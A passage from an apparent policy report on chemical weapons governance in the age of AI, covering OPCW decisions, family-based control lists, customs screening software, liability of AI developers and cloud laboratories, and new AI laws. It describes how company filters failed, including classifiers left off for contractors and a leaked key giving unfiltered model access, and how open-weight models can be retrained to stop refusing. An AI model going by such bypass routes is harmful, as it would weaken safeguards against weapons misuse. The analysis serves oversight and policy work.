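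In 2003 the OPCW's scientific advisers judged it unlikely that anyone would find a chemical of this kind with a sufficient margin of safety, according to their report, quoted in CBW Events. They later explained that a drug doctors can use safely in a hospital may be very dangerous as an aerosol, because people breathe in different amounts and react differently. In December 2021 OPCW members voted by 85 to ten that using such chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. Australia, Switzerland and the United States started the initiative, and 52 countries sponsored it, according to OPCW (2021).

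The decision names no chemical, so it already applies to any drug of this type that software proposes in future. It costs legitimate industry almost nothing because it does not restrict medical and other peaceful uses. But it requires no declarations or inspections. It also came 19 years after the siege, which suggests that governments can take even longer to agree on a prohibited purpose than on a list of chemicals. The ten governments that voted against the decision may feel less bound by it than they would by a consensus.

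### Listing whole families

A list can cover new chemicals in advance by including a family, meaning all the chemicals that share a basic structure. Schedule 1 has listed families since the treaty was written, and the 2019 additions included families too. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) explains that a family entry can cover a practically unlimited number of chemicals, including ones that nobody has made yet. A designer who makes a small change to a known weapon may therefore still produce a listed chemical.

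Entries that cover a whole family of chemicals are hard to apply. A trained chemist needs time to work out whether a product belongs to a family, and a customs officer without that training is unlikely to manage it. Much of the burden falls on companies. A research laboratory that makes thousands of new molecules a year would have to check each one. A broad definition could also cover a useful molecule, and if the family were on Schedule 1, the limits on making and trading it could end a promising commercial product.

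Governments can keep this burden down by choosing chemical families with few or no lawful uses. This is worth doing, but it would cover close relatives of known weapons and not unfamiliar kinds of poison.

### Software for customs officers and suppliers

Checking a shipment against a list can be hard even for familiar chemicals, because one chemical can have many names and slightly different forms of it have different registry numbers. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, worked with chemists at American University on a program that turns a name or number into a chemical structure and compares it with eight control lists, including the families of chemicals on them.

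In tests in 2022 the prototype worked under the right conditions, but it was not ready for use at a border post because it could not read a customs form or check many items at once, and its users had to look things up in other databases. In 2024 the centre held workshops that included officials from 13 countries, who said such tools had to be affordable and work without an internet connection (Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024)). The officials also had very little time for each shipment, so participants favoured running the check when the shipper submits its documents.

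American University has since released a free web application by Stefano Costanzi, one of the chemists who developed the prototype. It recognises both individually listed chemicals and members of listed chemical families. Customs offices can use it without paying, but those without a reliable internet connection would still need another tool.

Good software could cost industry less than the present system. Wrongly delayed shipments cost companies money, and a quick, accurate check should cause fewer delays than an officer trying to interpret a chemical name. Companies would still have to fit the software into their ordering systems and deal with false matches. The pharmaceutical industry already uses similar programs to comply with drug laws, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes these as a possible starting point. It adds that such a tool could make it easier to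 put families of chemicals on control lists, since the main objection to listing families is that people at the border cannot apply the listings.

But these programs compare a chemical with a list, so a poison outside every listed family would pass. Developers could flag any chemical that a model predicts to be highly toxic, using much the same kind of prediction that produced the 40,000 molecules. That would catch more new poisons, but it would also stop many pesticides and medicines, and somebody would have to review each one.

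### Relying more on purpose

The remaining option is to judge any chemical by its intended use. Catch-all export licensing already does this, as do suppliers who question unusual orders. Soon after the Urbina paper was published, Sam Weiss Evans argued in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that oversight based on lists of known dangers would have "very limited, though still essential, utility". Evans was writing mainly about biology, where he wanted funders, reviewers and scientists to consider security throughout a project.

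This approach can cover newly invented chemicals, but it makes more work for legitimate businesses. A company can check a list and get a clear answer, whereas a rule about purpose requires it to investigate the customer, keep records and sometimes turn down a sale on a suspicion that may be wrong. Large chemical companies have staff for this, but a small distributor may not. Evans's proposal would also take up researchers' time, and he concedes that most of them have no incentive to take part.

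Officials also need the legal power to act when they suspect that a chemical is intended for a prohibited purpose, and many countries' laws do not fully give them that power. Updating those laws would do more to address new poisons than adding another entry to the Schedules, and it would add little burden for companies in countries that already have good laws.

Lists are still the better tool for chemicals governments already know are dangerous, because they are easier to enforce. Existing lists could also help against a new, unlisted poison if making it requires ingredients that are already controlled.

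### Who would want a new poison?

Terrorists have had little reason to invent a new chemical weapon. Even Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State relied mainly on agents that armies had studied for decades and whose effects were known. Someone who picks a molecule from a computer's list has to find out whether it can be made and whether it is as poisonous as predicted, without being killed in the process. Software makes it easier to choose a molecule, but these groups were not held back by difficulty in choosing one.

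An individual murderer has even less need for a new molecule, since people with very little training have killed several victims with familiar poisons. The working group's concern that untrained users could find a new molecule is reasonable, but developing it would be much harder for them than copying a known one.

A government is the more plausible user of AI-designed agents. The Urbina paper warned of "an adversarial state or other actor looking for a technological edge". A state has the resources to test many candidates and discard most of them, and it might hope that a new agent would defeat its enemy's detectors or medical treatments. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok agents without modern AI, which shows that a government with enough chemists can already develop new agents, but AI might let a smaller team do it.

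An attacker who uses a new agent will not necessarily escape blame. Novichok agents were not on the Schedules in 2018, but British scientists still identified the poison used in Salisbury, and more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. A rare agent can narrow the list of suspects, because few governments could have made it, whereas almost anyone can get chlorine. A new agent would help a secret programme more before an attack, while the programme was buying ingredients and nobody yet knew what to look for.

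## Do the prohibitions cover AI developers and automated laboratories, and what is being done where they do not?

The Convention's detailed rules apply to people who hold chemicals. An AI developer usually holds none, so it has nothing to declare and no plant for inspectors to visit. The ban on helping others break the rules is the part of the treaty most likely to apply to a developer. How far it applies depends on national criminal law, and usually on what the developer knew.

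### Helping someone else to break the ban

Article I bans assisting, encouraging or inducing anyone "in any way" to break the treaty. That wording is broad enough to cover advice, and it sets no minimum for how useful the advice must be. A government that ran a chatbot and knowingly let a terrorist use it to plan a chemical attack could not easily argue that advice alone does not count as assistance.

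International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as the conduct of the state where it is based, so the ban reaches the company through the national laws that Article VII requires. A complete law should cover assistance. Some countries have copied the treaty's wording into a specific offence, while others rely on general rules about accomplices.

The treaty does not specify what a helper has to know, but national criminal laws usually do. The American statute makes it a crime to "knowingly" assist or induce anyone to make, acquire or use a chemical weapon. In England, a person who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if they at least believe that somebody will commit it. German law also punishes people who, through gross negligence, promote the making of chemical weapons.

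A supplier's criminal liability can depend on what he knew. Dutch judges convicted Frans van Anraat, who sold Saddam Hussein's government an ingredient for mustard gas, of complicity in war crimes because he had known what the chemical was for. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide over the same sales because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

### Who could be liable?

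A company that runs a public chatbot knows that a few of its users probably mean harm, but this is different from knowing that a particular user is making a weapon. A 1999 American law on teaching people to make explosives and weapons of mass destruction makes roughly the same distinction. It applies if the teacher intends someone to use the information for a violent crime, or gives it to a particular person knowing that the person plans one.

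The US Supreme Court took a similar view in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, arguing that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to stop it. The Court ruled unanimously that this did not amount to aiding the attack. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a chatbot composes an answer for the person asking, which looks more like help than carrying what users wrote, as Twitter did.

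A developer is more likely to be criminally liable if its staff read an alarming conversation and leave the account open. This gives companies a reason not to monitor users, since monitoring makes them more likely to acquire the knowledge that could convict them. American courts partly address this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But that applies only if the company already thought wrongdoing was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it, so a company that never built any monitoring might escape liability.

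The operator of an automated laboratory is much more exposed to these laws than an AI developer, because it makes the chemical itself. In a country such as Britain, it needs a licence to make a Schedule 1 chemical, whatever the customer wants it for, and it may have to declare its work as any other site would. For unlisted chemicals, its liability again depends largely on what it knew about the customer's purpose. But it has the full instructions for the experiment, so claiming ignorance would be harder for it than for a chatbot company.

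The publisher of an open-weight model never sees the users' questions and may not know who has downloaded the model. A prosecutor would have to argue that publishing the model was itself the assistance, and that the publisher knew what the consequences would be or was grossly careless about them. That argument would be stronger if the publisher's own tests had shown that the model could guide a beginner through making a weapon. In the United States, the publisher could argue that the Constitution protects publication as speech.

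No prosecutor is known to have charged an AI developer under a chemical weapons law, so these arguments are untested. Victims could also sue for negligence, which does not require proof of intent. The threat of a lawsuit may well make a large company more careful, but it would do little to deter a publisher with no assets.

### Export rules for information

Export controls cover some information as well as goods. Officials use the term "intangible technology" for plans, data and know-how that cross a border as a file, an email or a phone call. Australia Group members control technology for making the items on their lists, and EU law treats sending such technology electronically to someone outside the EU as an export. The catch-all rule for suspected weapons buyers can also apply to technology.

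Most AI advice nonetheless falls outside these controls, because they exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. A chatbot trained mainly on public text will usually repeat or rearrange public information, but it might combine that information into something no publication contains. It would then be unclear whether anyone had exported controlled technology, and whether the exporter would be the developer or the user.

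Publishing an open-weight model puts its weights in the public domain, so the exemption makes export law least likely to cover the releases that nobody can later supervise. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it excluded published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

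Export law fits automated laboratories better. The OPCW working group on AI notes that cloud laboratories may transfer both physical materials and technology. A laboratory that sends a product to a foreign customer is exporting goods, and one that returns only data may be exporting technology. Both therefore have a legal reason to find out who their customers are, even if no law specifically requires cloud laboratories to check.

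### What the OPCW's experts recommended

The OPCW's Director-General asked the working group to assess how AI affects the Convention, including how to recognise misuse and which existing safeguards could help prevent it. The group's members came from 14 countries and agreed their findings by consensus. They acknowledged that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI", but wanted it to join discussions of AI rules and perhaps contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry.

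The group gave technical advice and did not try to settle what governments should accept. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, their presentation of the results, Hotchkiss and Mousannif say that political considerations rest with the Director-General and the member states. Members could widen the OPCW's role, as they did in 2018 when they voted to let it identify attackers in Syria. Regulating software companies would be a much larger step, and many governments would probably object.

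Several of the group's 16 recommendations concern the companies that sell synthesis-planning software. The OPCW would keep an up-to-date list of these companies, with particular attention to tools that the public can use without an identity check. It would then tell the companies about the Convention and encourage safeguards. The group mentions checking a customer's identity, employer and purpose; screening requests for prohibited or especially dangerous chemicals; and testing software for dangerous abilities before release.

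Contacting these companies takes little effort and is worth doing, since some of them may never have thought about chemical weapons. But the OPCW could not require them to act. A company that adds checks may also lose customers to one that does not, and no supplier can check each request made to software that people run on their own computers. The list would be sensitive, because publishing it would show people seeking chemical weapons which tools lack checks.

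The group also wants a shared list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise misuse. It suggests including requests for toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual patterns of questions and attempts to hide who is asking. These requests go to software companies and laboratories rather than to the authorities, so the list would be most useful to those companies and laboratories, and it would lead to an arrest only if they told the police.

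For the OPCW's own work, the group recommends an AI system to process declarations. It would convert paper and scanned submissions to text, translate them, extract the important data and store it in a searchable database, with staff checking and approving each record. The group also suggests using AI to look for inconsistencies. This could help with the trade declarations that do not match, but it would not reveal a factory that a government had left out or a small group that declares nothing.

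The recommendation on automated laboratories is the most relevant to AI-assisted attacks. The group wants the OPCW to follow the field, assess the technology regularly, keep in touch with leading developers, and identify ways to govern these laboratories that would prevent misuse without stopping legitimate research. Overseeing these laboratories is more useful than monitoring AI in general, because they handle real chemicals and already fall under national laws on making and exporting them.

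### What member states have done since

The Executive Council discussed emerging technologies in March 2026, the month the group's report came out. Eighteen delegations spoke, but OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists no decision on the subject. This is unsurprising so soon after publication, but it meant the group's recommendations remained advisory.

The European Union (2026) welcomed the group's findings and offered to keep funding this kind of work voluntarily. Germany's Deputy Permanent Representative, Nikolaus J. Korczynski (2026), welcomed the creation of an AI adviser post at the OPCW. He thought AI could find patterns in the organisation's data and in public information that people would otherwise miss.

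India (2026) was more cautious. It only took note of the recommendations and asked members to discuss their cost and how they might change the OPCW's structure and priorities. It also wanted people to stay in charge of verification and the data to stay secure. These concerns are reasonable because the declarations contain companies' confidential information, and a government that doubted the system's security might report less.

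India also wants developing countries to share in the benefits of AI. It promoted the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of open tools meant to make the technology easier to adopt. China takes a similar position. At the opening of a workshop in Hangzhou in September 2026, Vice Minister Xie Yuansheng offered to help develop AI tools for implementing the Convention and to help poorer countries catch up, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). For these governments, the OPCW's work on AI is partly about access to technology, so they may resist proposals that mainly restrict access.

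The Hangzhou workshop lasted four days and drew nearly 50 participants from 31 countries, by Xinhua's count. It included tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary incident. An earlier workshop, held in Shanghai in 2025, had 39 participants from 28 countries. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes it as the organisation's first AI training programme for member states. The OPCW plans to hold such a workshop every year.

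Such workshops can help officials who have to write laws or question a company about its software. But attendance is still small compared with the Convention's 193 members, and neither workshop created new duties. A plan described after the Shanghai meeting might have a more direct effect. OPCW staff were looking at using AI to compare draft national laws with the measures the Convention requires. If that speeds up their advice to governments, more countries might close legal gaps that could let a company or an individual escape prosecution.

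At the annual conference of the Convention's members in November 2025, campaigners urged governments to go further and take proactive measures against threats from AI (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025, *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). By November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, so new software and AI specialists will have to compete with inspections for the money that arrives.

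### Laws written for AI developers

AI-specific laws can avoid having to prove what a company knew about a user, because they require developers to assess dangers and take precautions before anyone attempts an attack. Three of these laws explicitly cover chemical weapons.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025; Commission able to impose fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
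| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The European rules are the most detailed. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. For the most powerful models, the code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of four dangers that developers must always assess. Developers must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, add safeguards, send the European Commission a report on the results, and report serious incidents.

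Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Act exempts open-weight models from some duties, but the most powerful ones must still meet its safety duties.

California's law relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical weapon, if that help contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway would only just meet this threshold, and the great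 majority of chemical attacks would not.

The Californian law also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in substantially the same form. This sensibly focuses the law on uplift but leaves a lot of room for argument, because a chatbot can help by gathering scattered facts and explaining them to a particular user.

New York's law closely follows California's, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. It also creates an office to oversee the companies. Neither state sets a technical standard for how well a model must resist misuse. The federal government may try to block these laws, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

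All these laws decide which models they cover partly by how much computation was used to train them. This criterion is easy to measure and spares small companies, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. A developer that trains more efficiently could produce a capable model below the threshold. Specialised chemistry software needs far less computation than a large chatbot and will normally fall outside the laws, as will most automated laboratories.

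### Company filters, and eleven months without them

For most chatbot users, the company's safeguards are the main obstacle to getting dangerous advice. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Many also run separate programs, called classifiers, that scan questions and answers and can block a reply. Companies can also close accounts, inform the police and reserve less restricted versions for vetted customers.

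These safeguards can act during a conversation, long before a plotter orders anything. But private companies control them, and the public learns about most failures only if the company discloses them. Anthropic disclosed a serious failure in its August 2026 Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it in detail.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not cover conversations on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted staff to flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic concluded that many of these vendors could not have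 screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the users had written for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad ends.

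This is fairly good evidence that the lapse did not lead to widespread misuse, but weaker evidence that no rare, careful attacker exploited it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A real attacker would therefore have been hardest to spot in the red-teaming transcripts, and staff read only a sample of 30 out of 378. Even if all 30 were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been a problem, at the 95% confidence level.

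The clean result is also weak evidence of how much the filters help. Suppose one person in a million would seriously try to make such a weapon. A random group of 50,000 people would then have only about a 5% chance of including one. With so few attackers, a company could leave its filters off for months and find no misuse.

Anthropic looked for biological content in its review, so the results are not evidence about chemical misuse. Chemistry probably gets less protection than biology, because Anthropic said in April that it blocked only a narrow range of chemical content. The lapse is still relevant to chemistry because it shows that these systems can fail without anyone defeating them, in this case because the classifiers were not running. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

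Anthropic learned of a second failure that April only through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic contained the failure within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all this and for correcting its February risk assessment. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic is unusually careless or unusually open. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so.

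The new AI laws might not have revealed the lapse. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires actual harm, so a filter that was off for months would probably not count if no one was hurt. Requiring companies to report serious failures of their safeguards, whether or not harm followed, would fix this with little added burden. Aviation regulators already collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

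### Why open-weight models escape

A classifier works because the developer runs the model on its own computers and can put a check between the model and the user. People who download the weights can run the model without that check and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall their copies.

This limits the value of the filters on other models, because a plotter can choose which model to use. Suppose he tries five chatbots, each with a 95% chance of refusing him. If their refusals are independent, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one of the five has no filter, he gets help every time, however reliably the other four refuse. The filters then matter only insofar as the filtered models are more capable than the unfiltered one. A filter on the strongest model therefore mainly delays plotters until an open-weight model of similar ability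 appears.

Before releasing a model, a publisher can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse. It can also withhold a model that does badly in safety tests. Filtering is probably more difficult in chemistry than in some other fields, because much of what a weapons-maker would need is also ordinary chemistry, and removing it would make the model less useful to students and industry.

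The EU can fine a publisher that skips these steps for a powerful open-weight model, but the fine would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. A publisher with no business in Europe may not care about the fine. The law has to rely on controls that apply when users of such models try to obtain materials or get a laboratory to do the work.

### Which measures would stop someone?

A measure constrains attackers if it denies them something they need or brings them to the attention of someone who can stop them. By that test, the most useful new step would be to require automated laboratories to check their customers. A laboratory would confirm who its customers are and where they work, ask what each experiment is for, and compare the requested chemicals with control lists. A chemist would review anything unusual before the machines started. Large laboratories that negotiate each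 contract already do some of this, so the extra cost should be modest.

DNA suppliers offer a precedent. Several of the largest agreed in 2009 to screen orders and customers, but the agreement was voluntary and some suppliers never joined. Governments could avoid that weakness by legally requiring automated laboratories that take outside orders to screen orders and customers too. This would be easiest now, while few such laboratories exist. A determined government could still build its own laboratory, so the checks would mainly affect terrorists, criminals and states that need outside help.

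A duty to report suspicious users would also help. The EU requires shops to report suspicious orders, but no equivalent rule covers companies whose software receives suspicious requests. Without one, the working group's list of warning signs may improve companies' understanding without leading them to inform the police. The reports would have to be limited to serious cases. Anthropic's review suggests that this is feasible, since it narrowed 133 million exchanges to 62 unexplained transcripts that staff could read one by one. However, the contractors in that review were not typical users, and a similar search among the public would produce many more false alarms.

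Reporting chatbot conversations to the police would harm users' privacy, because people ask chatbots about things they would not tell a shopkeeper. A student who fears a police visit may stop asking legitimate questions about chemical safety. A high threshold for reporting, with a person reading each case first, would reduce that harm. Reporting would also push some plotters towards models that nobody monitors, although those models might give them worse advice.

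Workshops, codes of ethics and contact with software vendors can help if they reach someone in a position to act, though they do not constrain anyone directly. In the Texas bomb plot of 2011, a supplier raised the alarm because its staff understood why the order was odd. An engineer at a cloud laboratory who has never heard of the Convention is less likely to notice a suspicious order, and so far very few governments require such engineers to look for one.
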